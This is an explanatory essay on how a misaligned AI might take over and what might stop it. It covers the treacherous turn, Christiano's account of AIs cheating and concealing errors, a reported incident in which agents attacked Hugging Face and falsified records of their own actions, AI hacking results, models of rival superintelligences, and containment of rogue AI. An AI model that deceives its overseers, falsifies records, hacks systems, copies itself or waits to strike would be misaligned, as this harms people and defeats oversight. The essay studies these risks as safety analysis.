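Some sceptics expect that an AI attempting a takeover would act too early and fail. Training gives an AI little practice at taking over the world, and some of what it needs to know can come only from real-world experiments, which take time and can go wrong. Humans also start with nearly all the resources. A first attempt would probably be clumsy, and people would respond by restricting AI or making it safer. By the time an AI was strong enough to win, people would have learned from several failed attempts.

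This argument requires an AI that can plan a takeover but can't see that its plan will fail. That combination may be rare or short-lived. A more capable AI would behave well until it could win, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

Christiano explains how training could produce this caution. In his example, an AI that learns to get high ratings from people could cheat by flattering them, writing code that fools their tests, falsifying records or compromising a server to hide its errors. In the most extreme case, AIs disempower humanity so that nobody can ever go back and lower their ratings. Any lesser form of cheating backfires on the AI if people eventually discover and punish it. That punishment could teach the AI either not to cheat or to cheat only when nobody will catch it, and Christiano finds it unclear which lesson training would produce. He therefore thinks people probably won't see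 AIs progress steadily from small offences to large ones. Even so, he expects clear evidence from experiments before a catastrophe if the problem is real.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Cotra, who helped investigate, agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. AIs have therefore publicly moved at least some way along Christiano's range, which supports the sceptics. Cotra calls the attack a major warning and says it may be the last one. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, she feels it is "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. This is a personal impression, and nobody has a way to measure such a distance.

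The agents were mostly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. An AI with a narrow aim like this has little reason to hold back until it can defeat humanity, so it may well cause visible trouble early. An AI planning a takeover would have a strong reason to wait. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face can show what AIs can do and how poorly their developers control them, but an AI with larger ambitions might not give a similar warning.

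Warnings also help only if people act on them. The US military kept using OpenAI's models after the attack, and three months later Toh and Mullins, citing media reports, wrote that it was relying on them more broadly.

### How quickly AI is improving itself

A sudden takeover requires AI research to speed up a great deal, and there is now evidence that this has begun. The non-profit evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data from Anthropic and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Ben Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR also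 found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

These estimates are uncertain. The acceleration could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations.

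If AI capabilities start growing twice as fast, AI may be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra explains that a model's capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently its software uses that power. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If growth doubles to four units while computing power still contributes one, software has to contribute three, triple its usual contribution.

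Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental computing power. Tripling progress with the same computers therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra adds that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She guesses that AI now gives Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about ten times, and Anthropic staff have informally reported about 12 times. If faster progress produces AI that speeds up research further, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

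Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of this is due to AI. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more computers for their experiments. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli is concerned with the computers used for research. He uses a model in which

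software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so tripling both inputs triples progress. Tripling progress through labour alone would take more than seven times as much labour. After allowing for extra computers, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

If Tadepalli is right, even the sudden route depends heavily on research computers that fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. Governments can find and restrict these computers, and he thinks his result favours regulation that does so. If AI labour matters more and computers matter less, an AI could improve further before anyone could interfere.

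METR's evidence suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but it doesn't establish that this will become a runaway process or that the resulting AI could defeat an army. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and fighting a war is not such a task. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, though it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

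### Digital power and physical power

AI's ability to break into computer networks has grown very quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. That network has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models' predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute had announced only in April that a model had beaten a small, weakly defended network for the first time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that its fastest run took under five and a half hours and cost about $50 in computing.

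The models had some advantages that a real attacker might not have. The institute had turned off their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A company with alert defenders might stop the same attack. But a superintelligence would be far more capable than either model, so relying on ordinary network security to contain one would be unwise.

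A misaligned AI might benefit most from a break-in of this kind at an AI company, where it could steal a copy of itself, interfere with the training of its successors or hide evidence of what it had done. It would gain more time and more control over future AIs, both of which it needs for the slow route.

None of this gives an AI direct control of equipment that isn't connected to a network. Even if a model broke into every networked computer in the US military, Steckler's helicopters would still be under guard and need human pilots. But those pilots might get their orders, fuel and spare parts through those computers. The AI could send them to the wrong place or leave them without fuel, at least until their commanders noticed and found another way to communicate. How long that would take depends on how well an army can operate without its computers, which tests of hacking skill don't measure.

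## How the lead of the first AI decides whether rivals survive

A misaligned superintelligence that could defeat every army on Earth might still face another AI of similar strength. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the first superintelligence may never have such a rival, because it could gain a decisive strategic advantage. It could then keep everyone else from catching up, for instance by sabotaging the computers on which other companies train their AIs. He calls the result a singleton, a world order in which one decision-making agency at the top can permanently block any threat to its position.

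In one of Bostrom's examples, a six-month lead is enough. Suppose an AI takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence. After nine months it reaches a crossover point, where it starts contributing more to its own improvement than the rest of the world does. It then needs only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project that starts six months ahead of its nearest competitor has a superintelligence in month 12, while the competitor doesn't reach the crossover point until month 15.

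In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter that Katja Grace ran, readers disagreed about how large a lead would have to be to give a decisive strategic advantage. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world just after the Second World War by using its first atomic bombs on Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few more cities might not have defeated it. If so, even a monopoly on atomic bombs wasn't a decisive strategic advantage while the United States had only a few of them.

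In the same discussion, Christiano imagined a company with 0.01% of the world's resources ending up with 90% because AI research had suddenly become far more valuable than everything else. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast growth in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such growth, he saw little reason to think AI would be exceptional.

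### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein turn the question into arithmetic in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*. In their Lag-Attack-Defense model, the first AI prepares an attack while the second prepares a defence. The attack permanently disables the second AI if its defence isn't ready, and fails if it is. The model uses four lengths of time:

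| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | Takeoff time: how long an AI takes, once it exists, to start acting on its own and become able to attack or defend |
| L | Lag: how long after the first AI's takeoff begins the second AI's takeoff begins |
| A | Attack time: how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack |
| D | Defence time: how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence |

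Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, its attack can come at time T + A. The second AI starts L later and then has to go through its own takeoff, so its defence is ready at L + T + D. The first AI dominates if

T + A < L + T + D

and subtracting T from both sides leaves

A < L + D.

Takeoff time cancels out because both AIs need the same amount, so a takeoff of ten years rather than ten days would delay the attack and the defence equally. If the second AI had a longer takeoff, the difference would add to its lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention one possible cause, an "alignment tax", meaning that the constraints that keep an AI aligned also make it slightly less capable.

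Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that this result conflicts with Bostrom's example, where the leader wins because takeoff starts slowly and then speeds up. In their model, a finished defence stops any attacker, however much cleverer the attacker has become in the meantime. They accept that the shape of takeoff would matter if an attack's chance of success depended on the two AIs' relative strength. Bostrom seems closer to the truth here, since a defence that keeps out an AI of roughly human ability could easily fail against a superintelligence.

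The rival survives only if the leader's attack takes longer than the lag plus the time the rival needs to defend itself. A rival that can defend itself exactly as quickly as the leader can attack therefore still loses, because it started later. The leader also wins whenever its attack takes less time than either the lag or the defence.

Nobody knows what these times will be, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe each one with a normal distribution, or bell curve. The quantity L + D − A then also follows a bell curve, and the first AI dominates if it is above zero. To get its mean, one adds the mean lag and defence time and subtracts the mean attack time. If the three times vary independently, its standard deviation, which measures the spread, is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. The paper works through two cases, shown here with standard deviations in brackets:

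| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | L + D − A | Chance that the first AI dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 57 (3.3) | Almost 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 (4.4) | About 0.003 |

If the units are days, the leader in the top row has a two-month head start and needs less than a week to attack. The rival would have to be about 17 standard deviations luckier than average to survive. In the bottom row, the rival is two weeks behind but an attack takes a month, so its defence is usually ready with 12 days to spare.

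The leader's 0.003 chance depends on knowing the attack time quite precisely. If the standard deviation of that time were 15 days instead of 3, the chance would rise to about 0.22, even with the same average. The wider spread is easier to justify because nobody has seen two superintelligences fight.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards thinking that attacks will be quick compared with the lag and the time needed for a defence. In their example, someone expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days. Given the probabilities they assign to this person, the first AI has at least a 92% chance of dominating if it attacks.

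### More AIs and weaker assumptions

The simple model has only two AIs, and both know which is ahead. The leader always attacks and the rival always defends. They meet once, neither knows what the other has decided, and they can't bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax several of these assumptions, and most of the changes help the rival.

If the leader can choose whether to attack, it has to weigh its chance of winning against how much it would lose by failing. Suppose it values victory at 1, leaving its rival alone at 0.5 and a failed attack at 0.4. It should attack if its chance of winning is better than one in six. If failure would bring retaliation and reduce its value to 0, it should attack only if its chance is better than one in two. The rival has an easier decision, because being destroyed is so much worse than wasting effort on an unnecessary defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein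 therefore expect rivals almost always to defend themselves and leaders to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

The rival could also try to strike first, but because it started later, it would succeed only if L + A < D. It would also be defenceless against the leader while preparing its attack, which makes the plan unattractive.

An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has a reason to build defences. A stronger AI might be about to attack it while it plans its own attack, and defences protect it whether it is ahead or behind. This uncertainty is quite likely if companies keep their most capable systems secret.

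Adding more AIs makes dominance even harder. The leader must satisfy A < L + D for every rival, and dividing its resources among several attacks makes each one slower. If it had an 80% chance of beating each of five rivals, and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 33% chance of beating them all. The chance would be closer to 80% if all five ran on the same cloud software, because a single flaw could expose them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think AIs would be safer from one another if they had different kinds of weaknesses.

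They rule out bargaining because a rival that made concessions would have no guarantee against a later attack. If the AIs could make lasting agreements, that would also make several powers more likely to survive.

### Whether defence can catch up

The attack and defence times depend partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that in some kinds of conflict, when both sides invest more, the extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

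Their model of cyberattacks shows why. Suppose a system contains N flaws that nobody has found yet. The attacker finds a of them, and the defender finds and repairs d of them, each searching at random. On average, the number of flaws left for the attacker to use is

a × (N − d) / N.

In a system with ten flaws, an attacker can use only the ones the defender hasn't found. If each side finds one flaw at random, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. If each finds nine, the number falls back to 0.9, and if the defender finds all ten, it falls to zero. The defender does badly at first because it has missed so many flaws, but as it finds more, fewer are left for the attacker to use.

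Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. When both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate its troops at a thinly defended point, but when both are large enough, the defender can be strong everywhere. France built its Maginot Line of fortifications along only part of its eastern frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany went around it in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

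A weaker AI could survive next to a much stronger one if it finds and repairs every flaw in its own systems, because the leader then gains nothing by being better at finding flaws. The weaker AI has to be good enough to secure its own computers, but it doesn't have to match the leader.

However, one flaw may be all an attacker needs. If each side finds five of the ten flaws, the attacker is almost certain to have found at least one that the defender missed. If each side finds nine, the defender has missed only one, but there is still a 90% chance that the attacker has found it. Defence becomes reliable only when the defender finds nearly every flaw. The model also leaves out flaws added during the contest, though companies constantly write new code. And a superintelligence might invent kinds of attack that a weaker AI wouldn't think to look for.

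Some weapons may not follow this pattern, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect AI to favour attackers by helping them invent biological weapons or find an enemy's nuclear submarines. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence used them.

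Nuclear retaliation is another obstacle. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) says it is far from clear that a country with powerful AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, because the country would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could accept. A misaligned AI might accept much more damage than a government would, particularly if it had copies of itself where missiles wouldn't reach. But it would still need working power stations and chip factories after the war.

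### What a few months' lead is worth

In January 2026, Beren Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* described many AI laboratories as seemingly about equally advanced. Even a three-month lag could be very long in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, although a company that far behind the leader in an ordinary industry has hardly lost anything.

How much a lead matters depends on whether the first AI can disable its rivals by hacking alone or must build new industry first. An AI has already broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network within hours. If a superintelligence could disable its rivals by similar means in a week, a 90-day lead would leave them no chance to respond. If it first had to build the factories and weapons that Steckler describes, the attack might take two years, and a rival 90 days behind would have plenty of time to prepare.

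That test probably makes digital attacks look easier than they would be. The AI had unusual advantages, and breaking into a company is much easier than permanently disabling an AI that has backup copies elsewhere. A rival company could also shorten the defence time by using its existing AI to find and repair flaws before its superintelligence exists, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend.

On the other hand, the test shows how much difference one generation of models can make, since OpenAI's previous model had never broken in. A company one generation behind might have a model that is almost as good at most tasks but completely outmatched at the task that decides the contest.

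Release dates are a poor guide to the real lag between AIs. An AI that a company uses only internally could attack, or help its developers build a better one, long before the public hears of it. Release dates would still roughly reflect the order and the gaps if every leading company held back its best model for about the same time, but if only one did so, it could be much further ahead than it appeared. Outsiders can't easily check this, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show.

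Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far behind everyone else can fall. If the best of them were six months behind the leader's internal AI, any group with enough computers could be within six months of it. That would help rivals if a superintelligence needed a year to attack, but not if it needed a week. Spying could have a similar effect. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think it would make any country's advantage short-lived.

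### The case for many powers

Millidge leans weakly towards expecting a world with many powerful AIs. He argues that an AI can dominate by improving itself only if it can double its capability in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Otherwise it will be only slightly ahead when they begin improving themselves too.

Earlier writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, imagined doublings that took seconds to hours. Millidge says they assumed an AI would think about as fast as a computer chip, which performs billions of operations a second. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Training a successor also commonly takes three to six months, so a company with a three-month lead might not finish even one extra round of improvement before its rival started.

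Millidge also sees signs of diminishing returns, because developers have to keep doubling training resources to reduce a model's errors by the same amount each time. They also need more chips and electricity, which take months or years to obtain however clever the AI is. But he admits that he may be thinking too much in terms of how companies work today. An AI that learned new skills as it worked, as people do, could improve without waiting for another training run.

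Even an AI that pulled ahead would have to use its lead before its rivals caught up. Millidge thinks a cyberattack would be the quickest way to do this. The leader could delete its rivals' models, or plant small errors in their code that made their AIs worse without anyone knowing why. He suspects a superintelligence would be very good at this. Winning political power or buying up the world's computers would probably take too long if the lead were only a few months.

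If no AI wins quickly, the weaker ones could join forces. Millidge compares the situation to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a larger empire has more cities, science and soldiers, so it tends to keep growing. When people play against each other, they anticipate this and ally against whoever is ahead. An AI that could beat any one of its rivals might be unable to beat several together, which could lead to a fairly stable balance between a few powers.

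This argument works only if the rivals survive long enough to form an alliance. If an attack takes less time than the lag, the leader can strike before any rival finishes its takeoff. Alliances matter in slower contests, where the rivals already have a reasonable chance of surviving.

### How a small lead could grow

The opposing view is that AI-driven research could make a lead of a few months decisive. Suppose two AIs both double their capability every t months and one is L months ahead. The leader is then always 2^(L/t) times as capable as its rival. A three-month lead makes it 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every six months, 8 times if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times if it doubles every week.

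Capability is not really a single number, but the calculation shows why faster research could increase the leader's advantage even if every company benefits equally. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Halving the doubling time from six months to three would by itself raise the leader's advantage only from 1.4 times to 2 times. For the leader to become thousands of times more capable than its rivals, research would have to speed up far more, and do so before the shortage of chips Millidge describes stopped it.

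The lead could also get longer. If a company's best AI does most of its research and its competitors have only weaker AIs, the leader will improve faster than they do. Its lead could grow further if investors and customers preferred the company in front and it used their money to buy more computers. Patell and Guest accept that this compounding could turn a small American lead over other countries into a much larger one.

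*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Impacts, 2019) argues that one project could gain a decisive lead without a sudden jump in AI progress. Many people assume otherwise because they expect AI to develop as the Industrial Revolution did, with many groups buying or stealing one another's inventions. No single project could then produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. But a project that kept its discoveries secret could use everyone else's published work along with its own, so it wouldn't have to out-invent the whole world to stay ahead.

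The doubling time is therefore the most important thing to watch. As long as new models take months to train and need new data centres, companies a few months apart will probably remain close in ability. If AIs learn to improve themselves in days, a gap that now looks small could let the leading AI eliminate its rivals.

### The winner's goals

The inequality A < L + D has no term for the AIs' goals, so a long enough lead could let either an aligned or a misaligned AI eliminate the other. A decisive strategic advantage leads to a misaligned takeover only if a misaligned AI gets it.

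Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would be safer with several surviving superintelligences. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI dominates, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. If a large number survive, about 10% of them will be aligned, so humans will have some powerful allies who might be able to form coalitions with others.

The second half of this comparison assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. Companies use similar training methods, so if one fails to align its AI, the others may well fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, there would be a 10% chance that all the AIs were aligned and a 90% chance that none were, so having many AIs would protect humans no better than having one.

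Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that several powers could also fight a long war that killed people as a side effect. Millidge adds that competition might weaken alignment. An AI that spends some of its resources on looking after humans has less left for growth, so it could gradually fall behind AIs that don't look after humans. But he also sees an important advantage in having many AIs, because people could learn from a failure to align the first one and do better with the next.

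## How a more powerful aligned AI could stop a misaligned one

A misaligned superintelligence would be much less dangerous if people had a stronger AI on their side. Their AI could look for signs of an attack, fix weaknesses before the misaligned AI found them, and cut off its rival's access to computers and money. Its chances depend mainly on whether it arrives before, at about the same time as, or after the misaligned AI.

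### If the aligned AI comes first

An aligned AI with a long lead could help governments stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. It would first have to find where people were training one, which would be much harder if better methods let them use a few ordinary computers instead of huge data centres.

The law could also prevent an aligned AI from stopping a misaligned one. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an online analysis of whether aligned AIs could protect people from hostile ones, points out that an AI that obeys its owners must also obey the law, because the owners are liable for what it does. If training a rival is legal, the aligned AI can't break into the data centre to stop it. An AI working for the police could act only after the rival had broken a law, and only in its own country. An AI working for an army could act abroad, but that might start a war. Governments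 can close dangerous projects if they have enough political support, but they could do that without a superintelligence.

An action that permanently stops others from building such AIs is often called a "pivotal act". The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* expects one to be "risky or bloody" if AI progress is fairly gradual. But if nobody carries one out, it expects self-improving AIs to spread. The first to attack, having hidden while it built up its strength, would probably win.

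The aligned AI could instead make the world harder to attack, which would protect people from everyone's AIs, including ones it had failed to find. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses such a proposal from the research organisation RAND and finds many of the suggested safeguards too weak. For example, keeping a computer off every network did not protect it from Stuxnet, malicious software written by humans. The paper finds more promise in requiring several people to approve any dangerous action. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading each of five guards, and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of persuading them all. The chance would be much higher if the first guard helped to persuade the others.

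The commentary also warns that securing the world's infrastructure could take years. An aligned superintelligence might do much of the work faster, but only if people trusted it with access to critical systems. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steve Byrnes lists lack of trust among the reasons good AIs might fail to stop bad ones. Some caution would be justified, because an aligned AI may not stay aligned. Rendall and colleagues warn that competing with powerful misaligned systems could change it, and that early success might make governments and companies complacent.

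### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano considers a case where a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans with aligned AIs control the other 99%. He assumes that for any strategy the misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if they can decide later how to use it, which matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

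If the misaligned AI gets rich by running factories, for example, an aligned AI can run factories too and pay the profits to its owners. The aligned AI only needs to be as good as its rival at working out which plans succeed, so it doesn't have to spy on the rival.

The argument that humans would keep their 99% comes from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In Taylor's model, each player chooses an action and the players then divide a fixed prize. The game is symmetric, so players who swap actions also swap shares. Suppose there are 1,000 players and 10 of them form a hostile coalition. The other 990 can divide into 99 groups of 10, each of which independently chooses its actions in the same way as the hostile coalition. All 100 groups are then in the same position, so each can expect 1% of the prize, and the majority can expect 99% in total.

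More generally, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize. The 99 groups don't have to coordinate with one another, so the result holds even if the small coalition is better at keeping secrets.

The theorem assumes that the majority knows how its opponents choose their actions and that everyone has the same options. In the real world, the best way to gain resources depends on where you are and what you already have. Taylor says it isn't obvious how to adapt another agent's approach to different circumstances.

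Smaller majorities can also end up with less than their proportional share. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, then everyone in the larger group pays a dollar and the smaller group splits the total. Two allies who choose different colours will always make money together at the expense of the other three. On the other hand, Taylor describes games in which a majority that coordinates can take almost everything. Humans with 99% of resources might likewise get more than their share by jointly shutting down the misaligned AI.

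Christiano calls the assumption a plausible default rather than something he has proved, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may learn to build very capable AIs without learning to align them. One commenter on his essay observed that people probably wouldn't start with 99% of resources in that case. The example fits better in a world that has mostly solved alignment, where an accident or a malicious person produces a misaligned AI.

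### When a small rival grows faster

A 99-to-1 advantage lasts only if the smaller side doesn't grow faster. Suppose the misaligned AI's holdings grow 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, compounded continuously. After t years,

misaligned share / aligned share = (1/99) × e^(0.1t)

The two sides are equal when e^(0.1t) = 99, which gives t = ln 99 / 0.1, or about 46 years. After another 46 years, the misaligned AI has 99%. The aligned side could be getting richer the whole time, so people might not feel that they were losing.

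A larger initial lead helps little. If the misaligned AI started with 0.01% instead of 1%, it would reach half in 92 years, so making it a hundred times smaller only doubles the time. Halving the growth gap to 5 points would also double the time. If AIs were running the economy and the gap was 100 points a year, a rival with 1% would reach half in less than five years.

The table shows how much difference it makes if the aligned side acts after 20 years.

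| Year | Misaligned AI's share if the gap persists | Share if both sides grow equally from year 20 | Share if the aligned side grows 10 points faster from year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 40 | 36% | 7% | 1% |
| 46 | 50% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 60 | 80% | 7% | 0.1% |

Early superiority is therefore enough if the aligned side uses it to stop its rival from growing faster. It could adopt the rival's methods, tax its profits or seize its computers. These are easier early on, because the aligned side has 13 times as much as its rival in year 20 but less than twice as much by year 40. The aligned side also has to know what the rival owns, which could be difficult if the rival hides its wealth behind companies with human directors.

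A growth gap could arise because people want to enjoy some of what they have, while a misaligned AI might put everything into gaining influence. Christiano estimates that if humans devoted only a tenth of their resources to the future, the AI might end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He considers this a one-time advantage and suggests the majority could recover some of it by taxing savers.

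Whether the advantage happens only once or grows each year depends on how people save. If they put a tenth of their wealth into a fund that reinvests all its earnings, the fund can grow as fast as the AI's wealth. But if both sides earn 11% a year and people spend nine-tenths of their income, their wealth would grow about 1% a year while the AI's grew 11%, roughly the gap in the table.

### If the two sides are about equal

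When each side has half the resources, the aligned AI has to protect people from attacks while growing as fast as its rival. If it grew 10 percentage points a year more slowly, its share would fall from a half to a tenth in 22 years. Any lasting handicap is therefore serious, and the aligned AI could have several.

The alignment tax, such as having to wait for human approval before acting, could put an aligned AI at a disadvantage. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith distinguishes this from a problem that would remain even without the tax. Good values can rule out effective strategies, such as lying or exploiting people. A more cautious AI might also lose time considering whether its plans were right.

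Carlsmith's most worrying example is an AI with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that serves people could make a deal with a paperclip maximiser not to waste resources in a race, because both want something left to use at the end. An AI with locust-like values would refuse, because consuming the resources is its goal. Carlsmith doesn't show that anyone would build such an AI, but he thinks competition could favour AIs that value growth for its own sake. Since people couldn't bargain with these AIs, they might have to ban them or stop them from growing.

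Attacking may also be easier than defending. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* recommends several imperfect layers of defence, so that one layer can catch what another misses. But if an AI could take over using a single method, such as an engineered disease, excellent network security wouldn't help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that AI tools built for defence can help attackers. An aligned AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still need time to manufacture it and vaccinate billions.

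Diseases are a particular problem because humans need a habitable planet and a misaligned AI may not. Christiano's examples are an AI threatening to release a plague or to destroy the ecosystems people depend on. He notes that the AI might instead be the more vulnerable side, since machines need complicated infrastructure too. As an extreme measure, people could put some humans into cold storage and revive them after the conflict. Christiano thinks this could work, though most people would hate a world that made it necessary.

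A misaligned AI might also manipulate people instead of killing them. If an aligned AI aims to do whatever a certain person wants, an enemy can redirect it by changing what that person wants. People could protect themselves by avoiding almost all contact with one another, but few would be willing to live that way.

Even a very small group can gain by threatening destruction. In another of Christiano's examples, agents with 1% of resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of everything. The majority can't make the same threat, because it wants the world to survive. The threat works only if the small group can carry it out, so the aligned side could defeat it by finding and disabling its weapons first. Christiano has no strong view about how serious this problem is.

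Human aims are also harder to write down than the goals some AIs might have. Two AIs that want different, precisely defined things could agree on a compromise goal and pursue it together. People who haven't decided what they want would need institutions to manage their shared resources, which could be less efficient. Christiano thinks people already have reasonable ways to cooperate on this, so he doesn't expect the inefficiency to be a big problem.

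Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, made a deeper objection in the comments on Christiano's essay. Christiano wants AIs to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and leave people in control. But people make mistakes and may not understand a superintelligence's long-term plans, so Dai argues that an aligned AI that follows their judgement will lose to a rival that plans for itself. He compares this to playing chess against a superhuman AI, where seeing that your opponent keeps getting better positions doesn't help unless you let your own AI choose your moves.

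Christiano replied that an aligned AI wouldn't need detailed instructions. It could work out that its users want to gain influence and stay in control, get them into a good position, and ask them later what they want to do with it. It would avoid methods with downsides they would consider serious. This answers Dai's point about chess, but it requires people to trust the AI's judgement in the situations they can't assess themselves.

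Dai also suggested that a misaligned AI might deliberately choose methods too cruel for an aligned AI to copy, such as running computer programs that suffer. Christiano said it wasn't clear whether that was possible. It would work only if the cruel methods were much more productive than the alternatives.

### If the misaligned AI leads

An aligned AI that is behind has to stop its rival from using its lead, at least until the aligned AI can catch up, because it can't expect to win by matching the rival's strategy. The Lag-Attack-Defense model implies that the aligned AI will lose if an attack would take less time than it needs to prepare its defences.

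The defenders might not know at first that they were fighting an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security before recommending a response. A real misaligned AI could make this harder by imitating a foreign government, which might lead the AI's enemies to fight each other.

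Once people know that an AI is misaligned, they could try to contain it. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a dangerous AI had spread around the world. Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and coordinate its actions. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, where networks connect, and key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most internet traffic. But a capable AI might use satellites or private networks instead, and people would still have to remove its existing copies.

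Defensive AI could attack those copies. Vermeer describes "hunter/killer" AIs that would break into infected computers and delete the rogue AI. Another idea is "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. A hunter/killer AI would have to beat its target while remaining under human control, but Vermeer suspects that the restrictions that kept it under control might also make it too weak to win.

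However, a defensive AI could use entire data centres, while a rogue AI might have to steal computing power from many separate machines. Vermeer thinks this advantage could make up for the restrictions. The advantage would disappear if the misaligned AI already ran the biggest data centres, which could happen if its developer hadn't realised it was misaligned.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work reliably against an AI that had spread around the world, so preventing that spread is extremely important. The defensive AIs he considers are narrow tools rather than superintelligences, and an aligned superintelligence only slightly behind its rival could probably do better. But it would still need people to give it computers and permission to act quickly, so they would have to arrange both before a crisis.

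### Whether the less scrupulous AI usually wins

Some people think that if aligned and misaligned AIs compete, the worst one will usually win because it will do things the others won't. For example, a misaligned AI can steal money and break into any computer it can reach, while an aligned one may have to ask permission or wait for a court order.

Ruthlessness is more likely to be decisive when the two sides start with similar resources. Suppose it makes each unit of resources 1.5 times as effective, and influence is proportional to effective resources. A ruthless side that starts with half the resources would get 60% of the influence, but one that starts with 1% would get only about 1.5%. It would need to be 99 times as effective to match the other side's influence.

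Being law-abiding also has advantages. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that a defensive AI may have legal access to money and workers, public credibility, and help from the authorities. Criminals are less scrupulous than the police, but in most countries they don't defeat the state, which has far more people and money. An AI known for breaking agreements would have trouble finding trading partners, though it could avoid this for a while by hiding what it had done.

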